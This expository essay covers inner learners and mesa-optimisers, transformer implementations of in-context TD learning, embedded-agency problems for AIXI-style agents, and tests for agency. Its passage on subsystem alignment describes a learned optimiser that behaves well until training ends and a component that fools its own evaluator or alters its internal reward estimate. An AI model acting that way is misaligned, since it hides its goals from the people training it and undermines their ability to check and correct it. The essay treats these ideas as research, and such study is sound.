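It is less obvious why a network already being trained with RL would develop a second learner inside it. Abram Demski asked why training wouldn't simply fill in the right values, and suggested two reasons an inner learner might develop instead. It could use more frequent rewards of its own when the training rewards are rare, and it could adapt faster when the training algorithm learns too slowly for the situation. Another participant in the same online discussion added that an inner learner can specialise in one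 family of tasks, which should make it much quicker than the general algorithm that produced it.

Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term mesa-optimiser, proposed a reason based on timing. A training algorithm gets new information only after the network has acted and the result has come in. If acting well requires a computation on the latest observations, the network has to do it, because the training algorithm would be too late.

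A commenter objected that an RL algorithm can change the weights after every step. What the network learns from one pull of a slot machine is useful only if it lasts until the next, and by then the algorithm could already have stored the same information in the weights. The commenter still expected a network with memory to learn how to learn if trained this way on many slot machines, reasoning that gradient descent is poorly suited to keeping a tally. It changes the weights in small local steps, while a network can change its activations by any amount.

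Hubinger answered with the example of text prediction, where a model has to work out the writer's aim from the prompt before it predicts any words. The commenter accepted that this was learning in the everyday sense but doubted that it required an inner RL algorithm.

The dispute doesn't matter for a predictor with frozen weights, because it has to keep the counts in its activations. It matters more for systems that keep changing their weights as they act, such as brains. A brain's connections change throughout life, so the argument from hidden information doesn't by itself show that a brain needs a separate inner learner.

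### Search, control and learning

The discussion began with a 2018 experiment by Jane Wang and colleagues, in which networks trained by RL kept improving after their weights were fixed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that people were making too much of such results, because they followed from basic RL theory. A network that plays *Pong* uses the ball's position to choose its moves, and a network that plays slot machines likewise uses past payouts to choose a machine. Shah accepted that the second network's behaviour was a learning algorithm, but thought that anyone who worked out the best policy would have predicted it. He regarded the experiment as approximately zero evidence that networks search internally for good plans. Hubinger agreed, and considered this the same point as his own argument about timing.

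Shah seems right about search, since a network that adds one to a tally and compares two fractions doesn't generate any plans. But his reply gives more reason to expect inner learners, because it implies that a network that depends on its observations will normally contain one when the task is hidden and the observations include rewards. This supports the first half of Leventov's conjecture, though it also makes the conjecture less remarkable.

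Demski separated three things that people had been calling learned optimisation. An inner *searcher* compares options by an objective. An inner *controller* steers towards a target without comparing alternatives, as a thermostat does. An inner *learner* gets better at its task while the weights stay fixed. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser covers only search, and *Selection vs Control* objects that this leaves out control processes, including some far more powerful than a thermostat. Demski considered simple controllers less worrying than searchers because they don't plan with a model of the world. He worried more about an inner RL algorithm, which could adapt to new situations and produce novel behaviour even if it never searched.

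He also used an example about weather to show how gradually prediction turns into learning. In the simplest version, rain always lasts two days, and a predictor needs only that rule. If rain instead makes rain more likely the next day, a single wet day improves the predictor's forecasts of further rain, which looks a little like learning from one example. If longer wet spells are also more likely to continue, each additional wet day improves the forecasts further. Finally, the rules themselves might change over time, so that wet and dry days alternate for a while, then follow no pattern, then repeat in a cycle of two wet days and one dry. A good predictor now has to infer the current rules from recent days. Such a predictor resembles a general-purpose learner, but it is still only a good model of the weather and contains no new agent.

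The weather predictor may do the same arithmetic as the lever player. If each day has the same unknown chance of rain, three wet days and one dry day put the probability of rain tomorrow at 4/6. But rain isn't a reward, and the forecast doesn't choose an action. So an inner learner can become a reinforcement learner without any new mechanism, as long as it estimates reward and its estimates affect what the system does.

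Demski thought that learning a task from examples was still meaningfully different from recognising a task learned earlier. A language model that answers sums correctly after seeing a few examples has probably recognised that it is supposed to do arithmetic, which it already knew how to do. One commenter replied that the difference was a matter of degree, more like the difference between warm and hot water than between water and ice. Learning and recognition are hard to separate in the slot machine example, because a network that has seen thousands of machines in training could be said to recognise which kind it faces, but it does so by counting payouts.

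### Conditions that favour learned optimisers

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues asked which kinds of training would tend to produce a learned optimiser. They argued mainly from theory because they expected learned optimisation to occur mostly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

Their main condition is variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network for each situation, or on building a network that does x bits of optimising for itself whenever it meets a situation. Building such a network costs f(x) bits. The best x is then the one that maximises

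(P − f(x)) / N + x

The tuning has to be divided among all N situations, while the network can apply its full x bits to whichever situation it is in. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², then with 20 situations the best choice is x = 10, which yields 505 bits per situation, only slightly more than the 500 from tuning alone. With 1,000 situations, the best choice is x = 100. All the training then goes into building the inner optimiser, which yields 100 bits per situation, compared with 10 from tuning alone. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it explains why training would not favour an optimiser for a game like tic-tac-toe, which a few simple rules can solve.

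Another condition is pressure towards simple solutions. A list of every turn in a long maze is a longer program than a general method for finding paths, so a training process that favours short programs might find the general method even if it only ever uses one maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because it favours solutions worked out in advance. Memory helps, since a network that stores intermediate results has longer to compute. Training a system to predict people may also help, because it might require something similar to human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another.

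Training also has to be able to find the optimiser. Gradient descent improves a network step by step, so it may miss an algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. This is less of a problem for a network that learns which lever to pull than for one that plans. Repeating a winning choice and switching after a loss beats chance, and remembering more results works better still, so small improvements could lead to a network that keeps a full tally of each lever's results.

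These conditions apply to some active inference agents more than others. If the designer includes the levers' odds among the hidden states in the agent's model, the agent computes the counts as part of its ordinary beliefs and needs no additional learner. The argument is stronger when a trained neural network supplies the model or the policy, because nobody has specified how the network should track unknown odds.

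### One TD update in one layer

Hidden information explains why a network would learn from rewards while its weights are fixed, which researchers call *in-context reinforcement learning*. This explanation doesn't establish which algorithm the network would use. Some recent papers answer that question exactly for transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of columns of numbers, and each layer updates all of them. In the attention step, a layer adds to each column a weighted sum of information from other columns. The weights depend on how well the columns' contents match. Standard attention passes the match scores through the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. *Linear attention*, a common simplification in theoretical work, uses the raw scores as weights.

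Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied *policy evaluation*, in which a transformer estimates the value of a state from a record of an agent following a fixed policy. A list of features φ describes each state, and the estimated value is w · φ, a weighted sum of the features. The input has one column for each of the n recorded steps. Column j contains the features φ_j of the state, the discounted features γφ_{j+1} of the next state, and the reward R_{j+1}. A final column contains the features of the state being evaluated, with zeros below them.

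The team chose weights that let a layer change only the bottom entry of each column, where the reward starts out. To the bottom entry of column i, the layer adds the average over all recorded steps j of

(bottom entry of column j) × α φ_j · (γφ_{i+1} − φ_i)

In the first layer the bottom entries of the recorded steps are rewards. After that layer, the entry for step i is R_{i+1} + γw · φ_{i+1} − w · φ_i, where w is α/n times the sum of each reward multiplied by its state's features. This is the TD error for step i, so the row that contained rewards now contains TD errors. The next layer does the same with these errors. Layer by layer, the network therefore carries out

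w_{l+1} = w_l + (α/n) Σ_j [R_{j+1} + γw_l · φ_{j+1} − w_l · φ_j] φ_j

starting from w = 0. This is TD learning in its batch form, which averages over the whole record before each update. The bottom entry of the final column is minus the estimated value of the state in question, so the network's output is that entry with its sign reversed.

For example, in a two-step record, a rat walks from a corridor to a junction and gets nothing, then walks from the junction to the cheese, which is worth 1 and ends the run. Each place has its own feature, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1 throughout. Since n is 2, each layer moves a value by half its TD error.

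| Layer | TD error, corridor | TD error, junction | New value, corridor | New value, junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

With more layers, the values approach the correct ones, 0.9 and 1. The weights are the same in every layer and would work equally well for another maze.

### Whether training finds these weights

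The construction proves that a transformer can run TD learning, but not that training would produce such weights. Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore started a three-layer network from other weights and trained it on 4,000 randomly generated versions of Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which an agent moves along a line of states. They let every weight change and used ordinary TD learning to improve the network's value estimates. On average over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched the construction, up to a scaling factor. Training selected only for good estimates, and it produced TD even though the same network could have run a rival method called residual gradient.

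TD learning did not appear when the features or the transitions between states were the same in every task. This fits the condition about variety, since a network trained on nearly the same chain in every task can store the necessary information in its weights.

Their proof about training is weaker than their experiment. For a single layer, they identified a small set of weights that training, on average, never leaves once it has entered, and some of the weights in this set implement TD. They did not prove that training enters the set.

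Wang, Chandra and Zhang extended the theory to many layers. They proved that with the TD weights, the network's estimate approaches the true value as layers are added, and the error shrinks at least as fast as γ to the power of the number of layers. For γ = 0.9 and 30 layers, that factor is about 0.04. They also proved that in the limit the TD weights are a global minimum of a training loss that measures the size of the average update training would make. A bad solution could also have zero loss if its updates averaged to zero, but the accuracy result shows that the TD weights are not a bad solution. Other weights might do equally well, or training might get stuck before reaching the TD weights. The proofs also assume linear attention and an input that lists every state with its expected successor.

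Their experiments bear more directly on systems trained to predict. Besides TD training, they tried Monte Carlo training, in which the network learns to predict the discounted total of the rewards later observed. Averaged over 20 runs, the network still ended up with the TD weights, so the algorithm it learned wasn't a copy of the one that trained it. This is the clearest case so far of prediction training producing a recognised RL algorithm. However, the network was trained to predict future reward, and estimating values is the part of RL that involves no choice of action.

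### Softmax, chain of thought and policy improvement

Three papers from May 2026 relax some of these limitations. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces linear attention with standard softmax attention. Its network updates the value of a state by adding up TD errors from the record, giving more weight to errors from similar states. The paper proves that the estimates converge if each state gives more than (1 + γ)/2 of this weight to itself. That share is over 95% when γ = 0.9, so the proof requires attention to distinguish states very sharply. In experiments with a partly restricted set of weights, the TD pattern appeared as attention became sharper during training. The published picture shows the weights at the point in training when they best matched this pattern.

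A chain of thought, in which a model generates intermediate steps before it answers, can take the place of extra layers. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction in which a single linear layer generates a new column of numbers at each step, containing the result of one more TD update. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the length of the record, because extra steps add no new experience. Since the steps are numbers rather than sentences, the result doesn't show that a language model's written reasoning works this way.

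All of these networks estimate values for a policy that something else has chosen. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) study algorithms that improve the policy. They proved that one linear attention block can perform an update of SARSA, which learns the values of actions, or of an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy and a value estimate together. They trained the block to reproduce the update that the real algorithm would make. This is close to predicting a learner's record, except that the target is the learner's next parameters rather than its next action. They also proved that training converges on the right weights if it starts close enough to them. On 100 new decision problems, the trained block earned about as much reward as the algorithm it had copied, but a single-head softmax version did worse.

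All five papers rely on constructions which show that a transformer can represent the algorithm, but their evidence about training differs.

| Paper | Algorithm | What training improved | Evidence that training finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Blaser and colleagues | TD | Predictions of value | Experiments; proof that one-layer training stays in a certain set of weights once there |
| Wang, Chandra and Zhang | TD | Predictions of value or of total reward | Experiments; proof of a global minimum in the limit of many layers |
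| Xie, Chen and colleagues | Softmax-weighted TD | Predictions of value | Experiments with restricted weights; proof of a global minimum in the limit of long records and many layers |
| Xie, Chandra and colleagues | TD, one update per generated step | Predictions of value | Experiments; proof of a global minimum in the limit of many steps |
| Liang and Lai | SARSA and actor-critic | Match with a teacher's update | Experiments; proof of convergence from a nearby start |

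None of these researchers trained a network to maximise reward or to predict observations in general. They put the reward in a fixed place in the input. None of the networks chooses actions by itself, and even in Liang and Lai's experiments, a program outside the network turns the updated parameters into actions and collects the next record. Inside an active inference agent, training would also have to supply the reward signal that the agent lacks and make its actions depend on the resulting values.

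## The formal difficulties of an agent that is part of its world

In the experiments on transformers, the researchers chose in advance which numbers in the input were rewards. Brains, and networks trained for something else, have no such labels. Anyone who claims that an agent contains a reinforcement learner therefore has to specify which part of a physical system is the learner and treat everything else, including the rest of the agent, as its environment. Theorists have met the same difficulty with whole agents, which are also part of the world they act on.

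### Four complications

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four complications for an agent like Emmy, who lives inside her environment.

A robot that is part of its world lacks well-defined input and output channels like a video game player's screen and controller. If its world contains a second robot running the same program on the same experiences, it is unclear whether the first robot's choice determines what one robot does or what both do.

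Emmy is also smaller than her world. Bayesian reasoning starts with hypotheses that each describe the whole world and rules out those that conflict with the evidence, but she can't store even one complete description of a world that contains her.

An agent that is part of its world can reason about itself and change itself, and self-knowledge causes trouble even in a simple choice. Say an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the five brings more than taking the ten, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent found a proof of the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement is true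 whenever its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if the agent can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, it can also prove the statement. An agent that searches long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the five.

Finally, she is made of parts, which may work against each other. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four complications overlap. For example, Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to change.

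### Parts that work against the whole

Demski and Garrabrant call the last of these problems *subsystem alignment*. Their example is an agent with an epistemic part, whose only goal is accurate beliefs, and an instrumental part, which uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable than the epistemic part, it may do better by fooling the epistemic part than by achieving anything in the world. They admit that treating the two parts as separate agents with their own goals isn't very realistic, but they think the conflict is hard to avoid, especially if nobody built the parts on purpose.

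A design is robust to *relative scale* if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally powerful. Generative adversarial networks lack this robustness. They consist of two networks trained against each other, and training can fail when one gets so far ahead that the other has nothing to learn from.

An agent might have conflicting parts because it divides its work. A system that builds houses may need a component that works on stairs, but a component whose only goal was to build stairs would do so at the expense of the house. Giving the component the whole goal would put a second house-builder inside the first, which would defeat the purpose of dividing the work. The component needs a smaller goal that still refers to the larger one, but such references are fragile, because "do X" can easily turn into "convince the rest of the system that I am doing X".

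Search is another source of conflict, since it may produce a learned optimiser with its own objective. Such an optimiser might recognise that it is in training and behave well until training ends. Testing gives only weak protection against this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that should print 1 forever, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The longest time a program can print 1 before it prints a 0 grows with program length faster than any computable function. Nobody could watch a program of substantial length for long enough to be sure that it will never print a 0.

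In the part version of Leventov's conjecture, the reinforcement learner would be a component of this kind. If its reward were an internal estimate, it might learn to change the estimate instead of what the estimate measures.

### Why AIXI cannot model itself

The difficulty is easiest to state exactly for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight. It then picks the action that leads to the most expected reward, assuming that it will also choose its later actions in the best way:

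a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^{−ℓ(q)}

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the current step and m is the final one. U is a universal computer, and the last sum runs over the programs q that turn these actions into these observations and rewards. ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight.

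AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. No program can do this for AIXI's own choices, so the hypotheses don't include a world that contains an AIXI agent or depends on what one does. This matters because the main guarantee for Bayesian prediction requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent gives the true hypothesis positive weight. If it does, its predictions almost surely converge on the truth, even in a world that keeps changing.

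Adding the missing hypothesis by hand doesn't help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two agents that try to predict each other. If the first agent's policy is missing from the second agent's list of possible policies, someone can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs and therefore its best policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that one changes the first agent's policy in turn. The lists therefore have to contain the policies that are best for agents who use those lists.

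### An agent that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions along with everything else. Hutter had suggested treating actions as random variables in this way in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the universal distribution M, a weighted mixture of all sequence distributions that a program can approximate from below, to one long sequence of alternating actions and percepts (a percept is an observation together with a reward). Its probability for the next percept is

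M(history, action, percept) / M(history, action)

The agent plans with these probabilities, so its own action counts as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Wyeth and Hutter test it in about the simplest environment possible, where each action is 0 or 1 and the percept copies it. Ordinary AIXI handles this well whatever the actions are. One of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which has a fixed weight w and always gives the true percept a probability of 1. The probability that AIXI's mixture of hypotheses gives to the whole sequence of true percepts can therefore never fall below w, which would be about one in a million if w were 2^−20. This limits AIXI's total prediction error.

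Joint AIXI has no such floor. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the true percepts goes to 0. The proof adapts an earlier theorem that the universal distribution can repeatedly fail to give a copied bit a probability near 1. If joint AIXI repeatedly gave the true percept a probability of 0.9, every hundred such steps would multiply the total probability by 0.9^100, or about 0.00003.

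Joint AIXI fails without coming to expect the wrong bit, because M leaves some probability for the sequence stopping, as a program may do. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a normalised version, which removes the chance of stopping by dividing each possible next symbol's probability by the sum of those probabilities. In any deterministic environment that a program can approximate from below, the normalised agent's probability for the next percept converges to 1, however the actions are chosen. The copying environment is one of these, so the two results together imply that the unnormalised agent loses its probability to sequences that end.

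The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the harmful sequence of actions must be uncomputable. Joint AIXI might never produce such a sequence itself, so nobody knows whether it would learn to act well in reasonable environments. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't extend to random ones.

### Repairs and their assumptions

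A *reflective oracle* allows an AIXI agent to include worlds that contain agents like itself among its hypotheses. The oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than q?" about programs that may themselves consult the same oracle. It answers at random in borderline cases, which avoids a paradox when a program queries whether it will probably output 1 and then does the opposite. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and both answers are consistent with the facts.

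Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that eventually converge on the right answers, though there may be no way to tell how close a given estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. They think its serious limitation is that it assumes unlimited computation, which leaves open how it would treat changes to its own reasoning.

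Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own policy. It predicts how it will behave later instead of searching through all future plans, uses that prediction to estimate the value of each present action, and takes the action with the highest value. Each choice slightly improves on the predicted behaviour, and as the agent learns to predict these improvements, its value estimates reflect them. Meulemans and colleagues compare this step to a simple form of TD learning. Self-AIXI therefore represents value by design, and it gets much of its skill from predicting itself.

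For this to work, the agent's true policy has to be among the policies it considers, which Catt and colleagues assumed. Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor used reflective oracles to construct suitable hypotheses in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also suggest that the framework describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the unjustified assumptions by having the agent sometimes explore at random, and the agent's performance then approaches the optimum to within a small margin. But Self-AIXI still treats its policy and its environment as independent, so it does not treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

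Meulemans and colleagues drop that separation. Their agent has beliefs about *universes*, each of which includes both the environment and the agent. Suppose a player thinks two universes are equally likely. In the lucky one, the player pulls the left lever 90% of the time, and either lever pays with probability 0.8. In the unlucky one, the player pulls left 10% of the time, and either lever pays with probability 0.2. A player who treats actions as outside interventions expects 0.5 from either lever. The embedded player reasons that pulling left would make the lucky universe 90% likely, which gives an expected payout of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, compared with 0.26 for pulling right. It therefore pulls left, even though both levers have the same odds within each universe.

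This is *evidential* decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. It looks like superstition here, but it can help when an agent and its copy must each choose whether to cooperate. An agent that counts its own choice as evidence about the other's will cooperate, and both do better than if they betrayed each other. Meulemans and colleagues proved that when the agent gives the true universe positive weight, its predictions converge on the truth about both the world and itself. The agent must also give every possible action some probability, since otherwise it couldn't work out what an unexpected action would imply. They show how to satisfy the grain of truth condition either with reflective oracles or with a predictor of their own that programs among its hypotheses can consult. Like the other universal agents, theirs is an ideal that no real computer could run.

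None of these agents resolves the first complication. Even a universe is a list of alternating actions and percepts, which assumes a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Orseau and Ring proposed a model without that assumption, in which the agent is some of the bits on the tape of the computer that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter accept that their model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

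### Two tests for agents

Calling part of an agent a reinforcement learner requires specifying its actions, observations and reward. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding the actions and the goal by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A stone blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change its shape if the pipe were wider.

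They illustrate this with a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.3, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

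The general procedure uses one variable for each thing the experimenter measures and another for the rule that governs it. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and records which other rules respond. The mouse's choice is a *decision* because its rule responds to the rule for finding cheese, and would stop responding if the choice no longer affected anything. Finding cheese is a *utility* because the mouse responds to changes in its rule even when nothing further depends on finding cheese. The mouse's position is neither, since the mouse would stop responding to slippery ice if its position no longer affected whether it found cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that the procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities if, among other conditions, every agent responds optimally to every change.

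The other test uses only behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system. A *device* reacts to its inputs by some rule, while an *agent* chooses what best serves a goal, with occasional errors. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over many possible agents or devices. Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 900 times more probable on the agent description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description won by a factor of over 200 million. A hundred random moves came out as 92% likely to be a device.

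### A network with two numbers

A very small network shows how these tests depend on the boundary. Its weights are fixed, and its activations hold one number for each lever of a two-lever slot machine, starting at 0.6 for the left and 0.5 for the right. After each pull, the network moves that lever's number halfway towards the result (1 for a payout, 0 for nothing). An output unit then picks the lever with the higher number.

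Suppose first that the left lever always pays and the right never does. The network pulls left forever. If an experimenter swaps the levers, the left number drops to 0.3 after one pull, and the network switches to the right lever and stays there. It has adapted to a change in what its actions do, so the choice of lever looks like a decision and the payout like a utility. Kenton and colleagues reach the same result for a simple slot machine algorithm.

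However, an experimenter could also count the whole record of earlier pulls as the network's observation. The network's weights never change, so its rule for turning records into choices is then the same for every machine. On this description, the network is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of trained RL policies in general. They count the training process as the agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

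The network also fails a strict version of the test. Suppose someone disconnects the output unit, so that a motor pulls the left lever whatever the unit picks. The network still picks left if the left lever gives a reward and right if it doesn't, although its picks no longer affect anything. A decision should stop responding to rewards once it can't affect them, so under the test the network would count as making no decisions. Kenton and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that agents optimise perfectly and never switch between equally good policies. Few learners in a brain or a trained network are likely to meet that standard.

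Drawing the boundary inside the network changes its apparent goal. Kenton and colleagues analyse an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. When the variables include both parts, the procedure finds two agents. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates and the actor's is a high rating from the critic, so neither has reward as its utility. If the experimenter leaves out the critic, the procedure finds a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions as accurate, though the first is more detailed. In the small network, the two numbers correspond to the critic and the output unit to the actor. An actor that could write to the numbers might raise its rating directly, much as the instrumental part fools the epistemic part in Demski and Garrabrant's example.

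The behavioural test is equally sensitive. Suppose the left lever gives a reward for the first ten pulls and the right lever for the next ten. The network pulls left eleven times, gets nothing on the eleventh, and then pulls right nine times. Treated as a device, the network reacts to the previous lever and its result, so it faces four different situations during the run. The formula used by Orseau and colleagues gives n identical reactions in one situation a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the whole run gets 1/2 × 1/11 × 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/396. Treated as an agent that knows when the levers will swap, the network makes one mistake in twenty pulls, which gets 1/420. The table compares this with two other ways of applying the test.

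| System and assumed goal | Probability as an agent | Probability as a device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, seeking payouts and knowing when the levers swap | 1/420 | 1/396 | 49% |
| Whole network, seeking payouts and expecting each lever to repeat its last result | 1/21 | 1/396 | 95% |
| Output unit alone, seeking the higher stored number | 1/21 | 1/120 | 85% |

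The first two rows describe the same network and the same pulls, and differ only in the beliefs the observer ascribes to the network. In the last row, a unit that merely compares two numbers gets an 85% chance of being an agent. The figure is so high because one goal covers all twenty pulls, while the device description needs a separate reaction for each of two situations. If the list of devices included the rule "pull the lever with the higher number", most of that advantage would disappear.

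Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs, so their test can't find the system's boundary. *Discovering Agents* likewise takes the variables as given. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated creatures controlled by small networks, notes that a full account of agency would also have to determine which elements of a larger system make up the agent. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects to purely behavioural tests because they can't tell agency from a good imitation of it.

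Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any test for agency depends on prior choices by the observer. On a standard account, an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to it. They argue that each of these properties depends on such a choice. In an RL program that uses a neural network, the agent might include every layer or only the last few, and this choice can change quantities such as the best policy. The boundary might also be a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that statistically separates a system's inside from its outside, which is the usual choice in work on the free energy principle. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

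Their conclusion still allows definite answers, because once an experimenter has fixed the variables, the network either responds to a change or doesn't. But it means the claim "this brain region is a reinforcement learner" is incomplete until someone names the region's actions and reward. This problem affects the algorithm reading less than the goal reading. Wherever the agent's boundary lies in the small network, a payout changes a stored number, which changes later choices. An experimenter can check this by altering the number directly and watching the next pull, without first deciding which part of the network is the agent.

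## Experiments on networks that go on learning with fixed weights

To test for an inner learner, researchers usually train a network on many related tasks, freeze its weights, give it a new task, and see whether its performance improves as it goes along. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this *in-context improvement*.

The weights do not change between attempts, so the improvement has to come from the record of earlier actions and rewards. A recurrent network carries that record in its activations, while a transformer receives it as input. Wang, Chandra and Zhang think the only plausible explanation is some RL process inside the network. But a tally of wins, TD updates or Bayesian inference about the task could each produce the same improvement. The improvement also does not show whether the network pursues reward as a goal.

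### Networks trained by reward

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network several episodes of the same task in a row. After each step the network received the new state, its own last action, the reward, and a signal if the episode had ended. It kept its activations between episodes and lost them only when the task changed. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task. A network that spent the first episode finding the reward could collect more in later ones, so training favoured exploration even though exploration itself was not rewarded.

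The team then tested the network on 1,000 new slot machines for each combination of levers and pulls. They compared it with two hand-designed methods that were given the distribution from which the machines' odds were drawn. *Thompson sampling* draws a possible payout chance for each lever from the player's current beliefs and pulls the lever with the highest draw. The *Gittins index* is the best possible method for an endless game with discounted rewards, though the team had to approximate it.

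| Levers | Pulls | Random play | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did clearly worse than the Gittins index only in the hardest games. To find out why, the team trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of a player using the Gittins index, and it did as well as that player. So this kind of network could implement a better learner than reward training had found, and could acquire it from training only to predict that player's choices.

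### Four tasks from psychology and neuroscience

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) tested a similar network on tasks that other researchers had used with people and animals. They used the results to support a theory about the brain. The network received its last action and reward as inputs, and produced an action and an estimate of the state's value. An actor-critic algorithm trained both outputs. The network represented value because its designers trained it to, but they didn't specify how it should learn within a task.

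The simplest task was a slot machine with two levers. With its weights fixed, the network tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the payout chances were 0.6 and 0.4 than when they were 0.25 and 0.75. Another network, trained on machines whose two chances always added up to 1, found the better lever sooner. On such a machine, a win on the left lever is also evidence that the right one pays out less often. The training algorithm had no built-in assumption that the chances were linked, so the inner learner had specialised in its family of tasks.

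In the second task, the reward probabilities stayed the same for 100 pulls and switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 pulls for another 100, with the two halves in either order. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple error-correcting rule to the network's choices. The best-fitting learning rate was higher when the probabilities were switching, as it is in people. It was also orders of magnitude higher than the outer algorithm's rate of 0.00005.

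The difference in size means less than it seems to, because the outer rate scales changes to the weights, while the inner rate is a fraction of the gap between an expected payout and a received one. A more informative difference is that the inner rate responded to the switching, while the outer rate was a fixed setting. Even so, the inner rate only summarises choices. The team fitted the same rule to an ideal Bayesian player, which updates probabilities and stores no learning rate.

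The third task has two steps. The player chooses one of two actions, each of which leads to its own usual room 80% of the time and to the other room 20% of the time. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities occasionally swap. If an action leads to the unusual room and the player gets a reward there, a model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat the action, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to choose the other one, because it usually leads to the room that just gave the reward.

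The network made the choices a model-based learner would make, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. TD errors computed from its value output closely matched those of a model-based planner, and showed no relation to the part of the model-free errors that the planner's errors couldn't account for. These results don't prove that the network plans, because the chances of reaching each room stayed the same throughout training, so the weights could store which action best reaches each room. The network would then only need to track which room was currently giving reward.

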